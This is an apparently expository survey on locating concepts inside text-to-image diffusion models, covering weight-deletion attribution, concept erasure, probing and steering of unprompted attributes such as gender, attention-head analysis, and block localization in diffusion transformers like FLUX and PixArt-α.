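Finding where a model stores the subjects it learned during pretraining requires testing one of those subjects. The most direct test would train two small models from the same starting weights on the same data, except that one model's data would exclude pictures of a certain person. Copying groups of weights from the model trained with those pictures into the other would then show which groups enable it to generate that person.

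To test an existing model, an experimenter could alter the part suspected of storing a known person, then use Textual Inversion to search for a new word vector that produces that person. If the search succeeds, the alteration probably only stopped the name from producing the person. A failed search would be evidence that the altered part stored the person, but only if the same search still worked after equally large changes elsewhere in the model. The experiment should also include people the model has never seen, because Textual Inversion can approximate unfamiliar faces too.

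## Removing individual weights and neurons

Causal tracing found layers throughout Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net that could restore a concept. But a single layer can have millions of weights, and restoring its whole output does not show whether the concept depends on all of them or on a few. Researchers have therefore searched at a finer scale, setting individual weights or neurons to zero and checking whether the concept disappears. A neuron here is one entry of a layer's output, so setting it to zero disables every weight that feeds into it.

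### Scoring every weight with one gradient

Testing weights one by one would take far too long, since the feed-forward layers of this U-Net alone contain about 149 million. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, instead estimate the effect of each deletion. Their method is called CAD. Let $J(w)$ measure how strongly a model with weights $w$ expresses a concept, and let $\tilde w$ be the same weights with those in a set $S$ changed to zero. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

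$$J(w)-J(\tilde w)\approx (w-\tilde w)\cdot\nabla J(w)=\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i},$$

because $w_i-\tilde w_i$ equals $w_i$ for a deleted weight and zero for every other weight. The score of a weight is therefore its value times its gradient. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 3 scores 0.06, so deleting it should lower $J$ by about 0.06. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all the weights.

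To erase a concept $c$, Nguyen and colleagues use the difference that its prompt makes to the noise estimate, compared with an empty prompt $\varnothing$:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

If $J$ is near zero, the word "church" hardly affects the estimate, and guidance has nothing to amplify.

They checked the approximation 1,000 times, each time deleting a small random set of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and report a good correlation between predicted and actual changes in $J$. Erasing a concept, however, means deleting the highest-scoring weights, which changes the model more, so the errors are probably larger.

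The expansion also leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose $J=ab$ and both weights equal 1. Each scores 1, so the predicted drop from deleting both is 2, but $J$ only falls from 1 to 0. Now suppose either weight is enough by itself, as in $J=1-(1-a)(1-b)$. Both score zero, yet deleting both removes the concept completely. The number of pairs that could interact grows with the square of the number of deleted weights.

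Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, measured how inaccurate such estimates can be in image classifiers. They removed random sets of 5% of the filters (groups of weights that respond to one visual pattern) from ResNet-50. Predictions from a regression fitted to 100,000 such removals had a correlation of 0.65 with the true effects. They also tested four methods that needed less computation. The best of these, which removes each filter alone and adds up the effects, reached only 0.34. Multiplying weights by gradients, as CAD does, scored lower. CAD deletes a much smaller share of the weights, which should make its estimates more accurate. It also needs only a useful ranking of the weights to erase a concept, and the generated pictures show directly whether the ranking worked.

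### Deleting a thousandth of the weights

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues deleted up to 0.1% of the feed-forward weights (about 149,000) in Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net. They did this separately for ten kinds of object, generated 500 pictures of each, and counted how many a ResNet-50 classifier recognized. Deleting the weights for "church" cut the share of church pictures recognized from 76.2% to 1.6%. The average for the other nine objects fell from 78.4% to 73.5%.

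They compared CAD with four other methods. ESD fine-tunes the U-Net, UCE makes a closed-form edit to the cross-attention layers, and RECE extends UCE's edit. The fourth, by Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, also deletes feed-forward weights but chooses them by their activity. Averaged over the ten objects, the results were:

| Method | Erased object recognized | Other nine objects recognized |
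|---|---|---|
| No change | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| CAD | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| ConceptPrune | 13.3% | 66.0% |
| ESD | 0.7% | 51.2% |
| UCE | 3.3% | 78.9% |
| RECE | 0.1% | 77.8% |

The selective loss is evidence of localization, because breaking the network would have affected all ten objects alike. But recognition of the other nine objects fell by seven points, although Nguyen and colleagues had hypothesized that other concepts would be unaffected. Those nine are also very unlike a church (they include a golf ball, a parachute and a fish), so the test doesn't measure the effect on temples or castles, which might share more weights with churches.

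Results for newer models are mixed. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the classifier recognized the other objects almost as often after the deletion as before (78.9% versus 79.4% on average), but it still recognized a church in 38% of pictures. Nguyen and colleagues deleted at most 0.03% of the weights in Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5 to erase nudity. On a standard set of risky prompts, detections of nudity fell by 87% in XL and 69% in 3.5.

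### Weights whose removal strengthens a concept

A weight can also have a negative score, which means that deleting it should make the concept stronger. To find such weights, Nguyen and colleagues defined $J$ as minus the ordinary training loss $L$ on five photographs of an object, then deleted the weights with the lowest scores. Recognition rose from 7.2% to 27.6% for cassette players, from 69.0% to 98.2% for chain saws and from 76.2% to 93.8% for churches. Recognition of the other objects fell by 0.4 to 4 points. Doubling these weights instead cut average recognition of the target object to 3.5%.

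Some negative scores are expected, since nearly every weight must score either above or below zero. More interestingly, deleting the weights with the most negative scores greatly helps the model generate one object and does little harm to the others. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these weights suppress knowledge the model already has.

Another possible explanation is that the deletions gave the model's pictures a look that the ResNet-50 recognizes, since this classifier had classified CAD's five photographs correctly. With $J=-L$, the lowest values of $w\,\partial J/\partial w$ are the highest values of $w\,\partial L/\partial w$. *Cones* used this same quantity to choose weights whose deletion made the model draw an unfamiliar cat, so there the choice of weights added information from photographs. Computing CAD's scores from the model's own pictures of churches would help to separate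 the two explanations.

The experiments that enlarged negative weights also show nonlinear effects. Multiplying these weights by 1.5 left average recognition at 78.3%, while multiplying them by 2 nearly eliminated the object. If the effect on the picture were linear, the smaller change would have had half the effect of the larger one. Recognition can drop suddenly even when $J$ changes smoothly, but the drop is still a reason not to treat a score as a weight's fixed contribution to a concept.

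### Choosing weights and neurons by their activity

ConceptPrune works without gradients. A feed-forward layer first computes a vector of hidden neurons $h$ and then multiplies it by a matrix $W$. For each weight in $W$, Chavhan and colleagues compute

$$s_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert h_j\rVert_2,$$

where the norm measures how active neuron $j$ is over a set of prompts. They do this for prompts with the concept, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh", and for the same prompts without it. They delete a weight if its score with the concept is among the top 2% in its row and is higher than its score without the concept. Since $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both cases, the comparison depends only on whether neuron $j$ is more active when the prompt names Van Gogh. They combine the weights selected in roughly the first ten of 50 steps, which gives about 0.12% of the model's weights, or around a million.

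In Chavhan and colleagues' own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the classifier recognized the erased object in 1.8% of pictures and the other objects in 80.4%. These results are much better than those Nguyen and colleagues obtained for ConceptPrune on version 1.4. Some of the difference may arise because Nguyen and colleagues had to choose an additional threshold value that the ConceptPrune paper does not explain. Nguyen and colleagues' table is therefore weak evidence that choosing weights by gradient works better than choosing them by activity.

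Chavhan and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the weights that were less active with "Van Gogh" in the prompt. This destroyed the object but kept his style, which suggests that style and object depend on partly different weights, although the evidence is a few example pictures. Similar concepts are harder to separate. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, also removed a few related breeds, and Nguyen and colleagues found that erasing Rembrandt's style could affect Caravaggio's, which is similar.

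Basu and colleagues (2024) switched off whole neurons in the two layers that LocoGen had identified for style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared the outputs of $W_K$ and $W_V$ for prompts with and without an artist's name, and ranked the 1,280 neurons by z-score, which measures how far apart the two groups are relative to their spread. Switching off the top 30, 50 or 100 neurons removed progressively more of the style but also made the pictures worse. Basu and colleagues suggest that these neurons also carry other visual attributes. The test prompts were among those used to rank the neurons, so it is unclear how well the selection generalizes. Switching off 100 neurons is also not a very small edit, because each has 768 incoming weights, for a total of 76,800 in one matrix.

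Other methods have found concept-related weights or neurons elsewhere. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (Yang, Cao and Xu, 2024) found them in the U-Net's residual blocks. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several later methods. Forget-It-All deletes weights in the same feed-forward matrices as ConceptPrune, but NeurErase switches off cross-attention neurons during the early steps, and RAZOR updates selected parts of the text encoder. Each method finds concept-related components in the kind of layer it searches, but this does not mean that the concept is absent from other layers.

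Nguyen and colleagues did compare several kinds of layer with the same scoring rule:

| Where they deleted weights | Erased object recognized | Other nine objects recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention layers | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention layers | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

Deletion was most selective in the feed-forward layers, but deleting weights in self-attention also removed most objects. Deletion worked poorly in cross-attention, where LocoGen succeeded. These results don't necessarily conflict, because LocoGen changes only the input that a few layers receive from one prompt, whereas a deleted weight is missing for every prompt.

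### Spread over layers but concentrated in weights

Basu and colleagues, using tracing, describe knowledge as distributed across the U-Net, while Nguyen and colleagues describe it as localized in a small number of weights. Both descriptions can be correct, since a concept could depend on all 16 feed-forward layers but on only one weight in a thousand in each.

CAD cannot show whether a concept's weights are concentrated in a few layers, because it limits the number of deletions in each row of each matrix, which spreads them through the network. Ranking all the weights together, without a limit per row, would show whether the highest scores cluster anywhere, although differences in typical weight size between layers could distort the ranking.

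Single weights or neurons may also be too small a unit for locating a concept. Suppose that a church raises the activity of two neurons by 1 each, and that a temple raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Both concepts depend on both neurons, so switching off either neuron damages both concepts. Yet the concepts are easy to tell apart when the two neurons are considered together, because each concept changes their combined activity in a different direction.

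Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) make this argument against searching for neurons in *Concept Acupuncturist*, and use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions instead. In SDXL-Turbo, they found directions related to nudity that were strongly active in a downward block, which Surkov and colleagues had previously linked to overall composition. Their evidence that neurons are too coarse is indirect. They point out that existing erasure methods often reduce image quality, but this could have other causes, such as deleting too much.

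### Whether the deleted weights stored the concept

Deleting a weight shows that the model depended on it, but the weight may only have helped connect the word "church" to shapes that the model can still draw using other weights. Shah and colleagues warn that setting weights to zero pushes the network's later activations outside their normal range, which raises the same doubt as adding noise does in causal tracing.

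Attacks on the edited models suggest that much of the concept often survives. Nguyen and colleagues tested CAD's deletions with UnlearnDiff, a program that searches for prompts that bring an erased concept back. It succeeded in 48% of attempts for churches and 68% for nudity. Because the attack changes only the prompt, the remaining weights must still be able to generate these things. The attack succeeded about as often against RECE (54% and 68%), which rewrites cross-attention matrices without deleting anything. Nguyen and colleagues count CAD's relative resistance as support for localization, but the RECE results show that this level of resistance does not require finding where a concept is stored.

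Memorized pictures allow a stricter test, because the experimenter knows which training image should reappear. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced such pictures to individual neurons in the cross-attention layers and switched those neurons off. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) deleted feed-forward weights instead. Different groups of memorized prompts led to largely the same weights, which the paper presented as proof that memorization is localized.

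Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, dispute this. They made the pruned models reproduce most of the supposedly deleted pictures by replacing the original captions with optimized text vectors. They also found 100 very different text vectors that all produced the same picture in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used each one to select weights for deletion. For the feed-forward method, two selections typically shared less than 60% of their combined weights in a given layer. Selections based on prompts for different memorized pictures overlapped about as much.

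The selected weights were therefore not specific to one picture. They may help generate memorized pictures in general, which would also explain why different groups of prompts led to similar weights. A church is a much broader target than one training image, so the weights CAD finds for it may be more stable. Repeating the selection with several text vectors that all produce churches would test this.

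## Probing for choices the prompt leaves open

Most of the experiments so far test a concept that the prompt names. The prompt "a photo of a person" does not mention gender, but the person in the picture still looks like a man or a woman. Prompt swapping cannot remove gender from a few layers if the prompt never mentioned it. An experimenter could add the word "woman" at a chosen layer, but that would test how the model responds to the word, which may differ from how it fills in a missing detail.

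The details a prompt leaves open follow clear patterns. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,217 gender-neutral prompts and analysed about 2.29 million pictures. The models mostly drew women in scenes about care and men in scenes about technical or physical work. Reducing such biases is the main practical reason to look for where in a model unprompted attributes arise.

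### From open prompts to steering

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, searched for these places with probes, mainly in Stable Diffusion 1.5:

1. They generated pictures from open prompts such as "a photo of a person" and saved the attention layers' activations at each denoising step, averaged over all image positions.
2. A classifier based on CLIP labelled each finished picture, for example as showing a man or a woman.
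3. They trained a separate probe for each layer and step to predict the label from the saved activation.
4. They ranked the layers by the probes' accuracy and selected the best two to four.
5. They generated new pictures while changing the activations at the selected layers.

Each probe is a logistic regression. For an averaged activation $h$, it estimates the probability of one label, say "woman", as

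$$P(\text{woman}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and training sets $w$ and $b$. Steering then adds a vector of length $\alpha$ in the direction of $w$ to the layer's activation $H$:

$$H'=H+\alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Steering adds $\alpha w/\lVert w\rVert$ to the activation $h$. This raises $w\cdot h+b$ by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$, so the probe's prediction always moves toward "woman". The generated image changes only if later layers also respond to that direction, so steering can test whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

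To reduce gender bias, the program picks a gender at random for each batch of pictures and steers toward it. Zaleska and colleagues measured the remaining bias with fairness discrepancy, the distance between the groups' shares of the pictures and the target shares. For two genders and an even target, it equals $\sqrt2\,|p-\tfrac12|$, where $p$ is the share of men. The unedited model's score of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10 on an average prompt.

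### Self-attention and cross-attention

Probes trained on activations after self-attention layers were generally more accurate than probes trained after cross-attention layers. For both, accuracy peaked near the middle block. Zaleska and colleagues then intervened at each kind of layer, with these fairness discrepancies (lower is better):

| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
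| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering after self-attention brought the gender split to about 56 to 44, compared with 76 to 24 for steering after cross-attention in the same transformer blocks. Image quality was almost identical with both methods. The researchers conclude that self-attention determines these attributes by combining separate random cues, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, into one consistent person.

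However, this comparison puts cross-attention at a disadvantage. With a fixed prompt, its value vectors are the same in every picture, and only the attention weights can vary. Self-attention computes its values from the image features, which differ between pictures because the starting noise differs. If the probes read each layer's own output, as the names of the steered layers suggest, the inputs to the self-attention probes varied far more. Those probes would then do better even if self-attention only passed on a gender that other layers had determined.

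Within a block, the two steering sites are also only one cross-attention layer apart, and steering at either one adds a vector to the same image positions. The better result may come from the better probe rather than from the location. Adding the self-attention probe's direction after the cross-attention layer would distinguish between these explanations.

The fine-tuning results also complicate the conclusion. Zaleska and colleagues generated pictures from specific prompts, such as "a face of a young doctor", and trained small weight corrections on them with the open prompt "a face of a doctor". Training self-attention worked better for gender but worse for age and race, and it left the model slightly more biased on age than before. The fine-tuning scores in the paper's main comparison with other methods are identical to those for cross-attention.

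A likely reason is that this training teaches the model what to draw for a particular word. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt affects the picture only through cross-attention, so a bias that varies with the prompt must enter there. The share of women differs between pictures of nurses and pictures of construction workers, so the starting noise alone can't determine gender. Cross-attention may set the odds that a "nurse" is a woman, while self-attention turns the noise into one particular person.

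### Whether unprompted attributes need a separate mechanism

Zaleska and colleagues argue that when the model draws a man, it handles him differently depending on whether the prompt asked for one. They trained probes to tell the two cases apart and tested them on new pictures, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes reached 62% for "a photo of a man", 71% for a woman and 89% for a younger person, but only 57% for "a photo of a sad person". However, the activations could differ simply because one prompt contains an extra word.

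The steering results suggest that the two cases have much in common. Probes trained on prompts that named a gender reduced the discrepancy to 0.087, and probes trained on open prompts reduced it to 0.089. The open prompts kept the pictures more similar to the originals (0.883 against 0.850). A direction learned from prompts that name a gender can evidently also shift gender when the prompt leaves it open. The gender result in the paper's main comparison matches the one for gendered prompts on every measure, so it apparently did not come from open prompts.

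An earlier probing study seems to contradict the advantage of self-attention. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on attention maps from prompts naming one of ten animals or ten colours. Averaged over layers, accuracy for sheep was 98% with cross-attention maps and 44% with self-attention maps, and accuracy for red was 76% and 13% respectively.

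The prompt explains part of the difference, because the researchers used the cross-attention map of the word "sheep", which depends on that word's key. They also probed only the maps, not the layers' outputs, and self-attention maps can leave out colour, as they did in Tumanyan and colleagues' experiments. The two studies therefore do not disagree about where a gender that the prompt doesn't specify can be read.

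### How much the choice of layers matters

In Stable Diffusion XL, Zaleska and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which typically produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They steered 100 pictures toward Obama:

| Steered self-attention layers | Success | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 selected layers | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random layers | 51% | 0.932 |
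| All 70 layers | 91% | 0.779 |

The selected layers clearly matter more than the random ones, but steering random layers still works half the time. This is partly expected, because 20 layers drawn at random from all 70 would include about six of the selected ones. Some pictures may also have shown Obama without steering, and the paper doesn't report how often unsteered pictures do.

Similarity to the original depends on whether steering succeeds, because a picture that still shows Trump will usually resemble the original more than one that now shows Obama. Steering every layer at the same strength also pushes the model much harder in total. A fairer comparison would adjust $\alpha$ until each set of layers changed the pictures by the same amount, and then compare success rates.

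Zaleska and colleagues ranked layers by accuracy on the pictures used to train the probes, which weakens the ranking. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, every layer they steered has 1,280 channels, the largest width in the U-Net, while the outer layers have 320 or 640. A probe with more inputs can fit its training data more closely even if the extra inputs contain no information about gender. Width could therefore explain part of the peak near the middle block, but not the gap between self-attention and cross-attention, which have the same width within a block.

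The selected layers are nevertheless plausible. For gender, they are the self-attention layers of the middle block and of the three transformer blocks that follow it. If LocoGen numbers layers in the order they run, those four blocks contain cross-attention layers 6 to 9, where LocoGen's windows for objects, facts and style begin. But good results on gender and age evidently do not require these particular self-attention layers, because *DiffLens*, which steers features from a sparse autoencoder in the middle block, left less bias for gender (0.046) and age (0.049), though more for race (0.401).

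The method also works in some diffusion transformers. In FLUX, steering ten layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, and steering the other way raised the share of men from 39% to 95%.

### From readable information to a cause

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) warns that an expressive probe can decode properties the model does not use. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used two controls for this problem when looking for scene geometry in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Prompts rarely specify geometry in detail, so the model has to fill it in. Their probes used the outputs of self-attention layers to predict which pixels belonged to the main object, and reached a Dice score of 0.85 at the last step, where 1 means perfect overlap. As one control, they applied the same kind of probe to a network with random weights. It scored at most 0.30, so the original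 result did not come merely from having many activations to choose from.

They then changed the activations in the first five of 15 steps until the probe placed the object somewhere else. The object in the finished picture overlapped the new location with a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 without a real intervention. This is good evidence that later layers use the information. The probes could also outline the object by the second step, when the decoded picture still looked like noise to a person.

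For gender, Zaleska and colleagues began steering only at step 15 because the probes were less accurate before then. Starting later also preserved more of the original picture. If earlier steps had already settled the gender, the experiment shows where an intervention can override it but not where it arose. The probes' low accuracy in the early steps does not rule this out, because averaging over image positions may hide a cue that occupies only a small area.

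Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, replaced separate probes with a language model that answers questions about activations. They trained it on about 2.5 million question-answer pairs from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For example, they could ask what colour the letter would be for the prompt "capital letter a". Across activations from steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, accuracy on details from the prompt stayed about the same, but accuracy on details the prompt left open tended to rise.

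Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while clothing, hair, textures and colours became much more readable in later steps. Accuracy at step 6 was much higher than a larger vision-language model achieved from the partly denoised picture. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers shuffled the activations between questions, so the language model was not just relying on the wording of the questions.

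Yamamoto and colleagues also trained small weight corrections to make the language model read a chosen attribute from the activations. They compared methods at matched amounts of image change, a control the Obama test lacked. At the strictest limit on image change, their method produced the attribute in 41% of pictures, compared with 17% for Concept Sliders, an existing steering method. At the loosest limit, the rates were 81% and 76%. When they used the language model to rank the network's components, the order varied substantially between attributes, which is evidence against all unprompted choices being made in one place.

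### Individual attention heads

The heads within one attention layer may respond to different concepts. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, scored all 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 34 concepts, such as animals, material and weather. At each of 50 steps in generating a picture, they compared each head's image queries with the keys of 34 words, one for each concept, and gave a point to the concept that received the most attention. Over 2,100 pictures, this gave 105,000 points per head. Since the 34 words come from outside the prompt, the scores can also reflect concepts that the prompt does not name.

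The scores measure only a match between image and word. To test the heads' influence, Park and colleagues multiplied each head's attention to the prompt's words by −2, one head after another. In a picture of a copper object, the copper look disappeared after 11 heads when they started with the most relevant, and after 71 when they started with the least relevant. Across six concepts, the average gap between the two orders' CLIP-Score curves was 10.12, compared with 0.62 for random orders. In Stable Diffusion XL, which has about 1,300 such heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads in the first order and 711 in the second.

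Multiplying by −2 reverses a head's contribution from those words and doubles it, rather than just switching the head off. The experiment therefore shows that changing the ranked heads this way can remove a concept from the picture, but not that the model needs those heads to draw it. The ranking also failed for facial expressions in XL, even though the model drew the expressions correctly.

The heads matched mostly the same concepts at every denoising step. This is compatible with the evidence that a layer's influence changes over time. A head could respond to "copper" at every step but affect the image only while the depicted object's material could still change.

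In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) delete one word at a time from a Stable Diffusion prompt while keeping the starting noise fixed. Their "spike score" measures how much each deletion changes the distribution of token contributions in each attention head. They report that heads specialize systematically across the denoising steps.

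Deleting "red" from "a red car" leaves the colour unspecified, so this method could compare how heads behave with and without a prompted colour. But the score measures only the deletion's effect on a head, so it doesn't show whether that head affects the picture. Deletion also shifts every later token one position earlier and changes its CLIP vector, so a head may react to more than the missing colour. Replacing "red" with a neutral word of the same token length would reduce this problem.

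Some effects depend much more on a single head than other effects do. Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, suppressed heads one at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For 77.6% of 500 prompts that reproduced memorized pictures, suppressing some single head stopped the copying. They also tested 300 prompts in which one concept crowds out another, as in "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", which usually produces only the castle. Suppressing some single head relieved the imbalance for 45.3% of these prompts in version 1.4 and 12.0% in version 2.1. Trying every head allows many chances of success per prompt, so these figures may overstate how local the effect is. Suppressing two or three heads together did little to relieve the imbalance and, in version 1.4, increasingly damaged the picture.

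In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues found concepts in small sets of directions that span several cross-attention heads. They could remove a concept by cancelling its directions. Ranking heads one at a time would describe such a concept poorly.

Small models trained on simple scenes allow more exact tests. *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers* (Li and Wang) studied a transformer with 36 cross-attention heads that places objects according to prompts. Setting one head's output to zero cut the model's spatial accuracy from 84% to 35%. However, *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that such circuits depend on the text encoder. With random text embeddings, separate heads read the objects and the relation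 between them. With T5, which had already combined this information, the model read both from a single token. A head's role can therefore change with the text encoder even when the model learns the same task almost perfectly.

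## Repeating the localization tests on transformer and autoregressive image generators

Most of the layers located so far are in U-Nets. Their layer numbers mean little in a diffusion transformer, which isn't divided into downward and upward halves. But a few layers could still control a concept, and different layers could still control content and style, as they do in U-Nets.

FLUX.1 has 57 blocks. The first 19 (blocks 0 to 18) are dual-stream blocks, in which text and image have separate weights but attend to each other. The other 38 (blocks 19 to 56) are single-stream blocks, which process both as one sequence with the same weights.

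### Giving one block a different prompt

In FLUX, block 8 normally receives text vectors that have passed through eight earlier blocks. An experimenter therefore can't replace the original prompt with a plain one at block 8 just by giving it the text encoder's output. Block 8 also passes its text vectors to block 9, so changing them can affect every later block.

Researchers therefore run the model on both prompts and copy text vectors from one run into the same block of the other, much as Staniszewski and colleagues copied keys and values to locate lettering in Stable Diffusion 3. The result depends on whether the program restores the original vectors after the swap. If it copies the plain prompt's vectors into block 8 and restores the originals at block 9, only block 8 uses the plain prompt. If it lets the copied vectors continue, they also affect the remaining 48 blocks, and early blocks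 will look important mainly because so many others follow them. The copied vectors can also contain information about the other run's image, since even padding tokens gain information during denoising in FLUX.

### Ranking blocks by attention contribution

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, ranked the blocks of PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX by how much a concept's words add to the image positions. For image position $i$ and text token $j$, the attention contribution in one block is

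$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\Bigl\lVert\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{O}\Bigr\rVert_2 .$$

Here $a^h_{i,j}$ is the share of attention the position gives the token in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector, and $W^h_O$ is the matrix that turns the head's output into an update to the image position. The formula measures the length of the token's update, so a token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little. With a single head, a token with a share of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.2 after applying $W^h_O$ contributes 0.1, while a token with a share of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 3 contributes 0.3.

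Zarei and colleagues averaged this over image positions, prompts and seeds, combined the values for the tokens in the concept's name, and selected the $K$ blocks with the highest totals. This takes one set of ordinary runs and doesn't require intervening at each block.

A block can make a large contribution that later blocks do not use, so the researchers checked the selected blocks by swapping the prompt. For "the Batman walking through a desert", they gave the selected blocks "a character walking through a desert" instead. In PixArt-α and SANA, this only requires changing the input to cross-attention. In FLUX, they ran both prompts and overwrote the text vectors entering the selected blocks. Their description does not mention restoring the original vectors afterwards, so the neutral text may have reached other blocks.

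They built a set of prompts called LOCK, with separate prompts for ranking the blocks and for testing them:

| Kind of concept | Concepts | Ranking prompts per concept | Test prompts per concept | Neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' styles | 1,108 | 20 | 30 | a painting |
| Copyrighted characters | 31 | 20 | 30 | a character |
| Nudity, violence and similar | 50 | 10 | 20 | a person |
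| Celebrities | 30 | 20 | 25 | a person |
| Famous places | 20 | 10 | 20 | a place |
| Animals | 40 | 20 | 30 | an animal |

They used CLIP-Score and a vision-language model to check whether the concept was still present. For styles, they used CSD, a measure designed to compare artistic styles.

### How many blocks a concept needs

They count 28 blocks in PixArt-α and 10 in SANA. When they selected the top 40% of blocks for each concept, the same few blocks kept appearing in SANA, while the selection varied more in PixArt-α. They conclude that knowledge is concentrated in SANA and more diffuse in PixArt-α. But how often each block is selected measures how much different concepts share the same blocks. The frequencies would still look spread out if each concept in PixArt-α depended on a single block of its own.

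The prompt swap is a better test of concentration because it shows how many blocks must lose a concept's name before the concept disappears. In FLUX, characters, places and celebrities disappeared much more readily than animals, and swapping only two blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP-Score for characters. Zarei and colleagues infer that FLUX encodes animals more diffusely. The difference could also arise because people and models still recognize an animal such as a giraffe after small changes that may stop a face from looking like Albert Einstein.

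The number of blocks that control a style also varies widely between artists. In PixArt-α, swapping four of the 28 blocks (14%) was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of artists, but Picasso's style took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's took about 12 (43%). LocoGen needed two of 16 cross-attention layers (12.5%) for style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so for most artists, control is about as concentrated in PixArt-α as it was in that model's U-Net.

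To explain the variation, Zarei and colleagues grouped artists by the number of blocks they needed and used the language model GPT-4o to assess whether the groups matched known features of the styles. According to its output, simple, abstract styles needed few blocks and detailed, textured ones needed many. This is weak evidence, because a language model can usually find some pattern in a list of painters. How well PixArt-α reproduces each artist's style may matter more. If it barely reproduces an obscure painter's style, a small change is enough to push the picture below the threshold, while a style it reproduces well, such as Van Gogh's, needs a much larger change.

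Twelve is also an upper limit on the number of blocks needed to remove Van Gogh's style. Blocks are added to the set in order of attention contribution, so some of the 12 may have no effect on the style, and a smaller, untested set might be enough.

### Ranking compared with exhaustive search

Zarei and colleagues checked the ranking of blocks by attention contribution against a search through all 28 windows of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α, including windows that wrap around from the last block to the first. The search took about 28 times as long. Swapping the prompt in the best window lowered the CLIP-Score for style from 0.2255 to 0.2023. Swapping it in the six top-ranked blocks lowered the score to 0.2061, which is 84% of the drop achieved with the best window. On CSD, the figure was 86%.

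The ranking is therefore a good shortcut, but it did not produce the best set of blocks. It could have produced any of the 376,740 sets of six blocks from the 28, yet one of only 28 windows did better. Some blocks must add a lot to the image without mattering much to the style. Zarei and colleagues do not give the average drop across the windows, which would show how much of the effect an arbitrary six blocks would have produced.

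### Training only the located blocks

Zarei and colleagues then used the ranking to decide which blocks to train. To teach PixArt-α a new dog from a few photographs, they located the blocks for "dog" and applied DreamBooth to the top nine of 28. Compared with training every block, the pictures matched prompts such as "a [V] dog in origami style" more closely. This approach also better preserved the appearance of other breeds and kept general image quality closer to that of the original model.

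All three results favour a model that has changed less. In the paper's example, the identity score checks whether huskies and golden retrievers still look right, so none of the scores clearly measures how much the new dog resembles its photographs. A model that had learned the dog poorly could do well on all of them. Training nine randomly chosen blocks would show whether the choice of blocks matters or only the smaller number of trained weights.

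To remove a style, the researchers trained five blocks to respond to an artist's name as the original model responds to "a painting". They tested the 30 artists whose styles PixArt-α reproduces best. After 200 steps, training only these blocks had removed the styles about as well as full training and done less damage to other concepts. It was also 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. The prompt swap needed more than five blocks for Van Gogh, but the two results are compatible because a swap only withholds the name from a block, while training can make the block push the picture toward an ordinary painting.

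### Disagreement about the early blocks of FLUX

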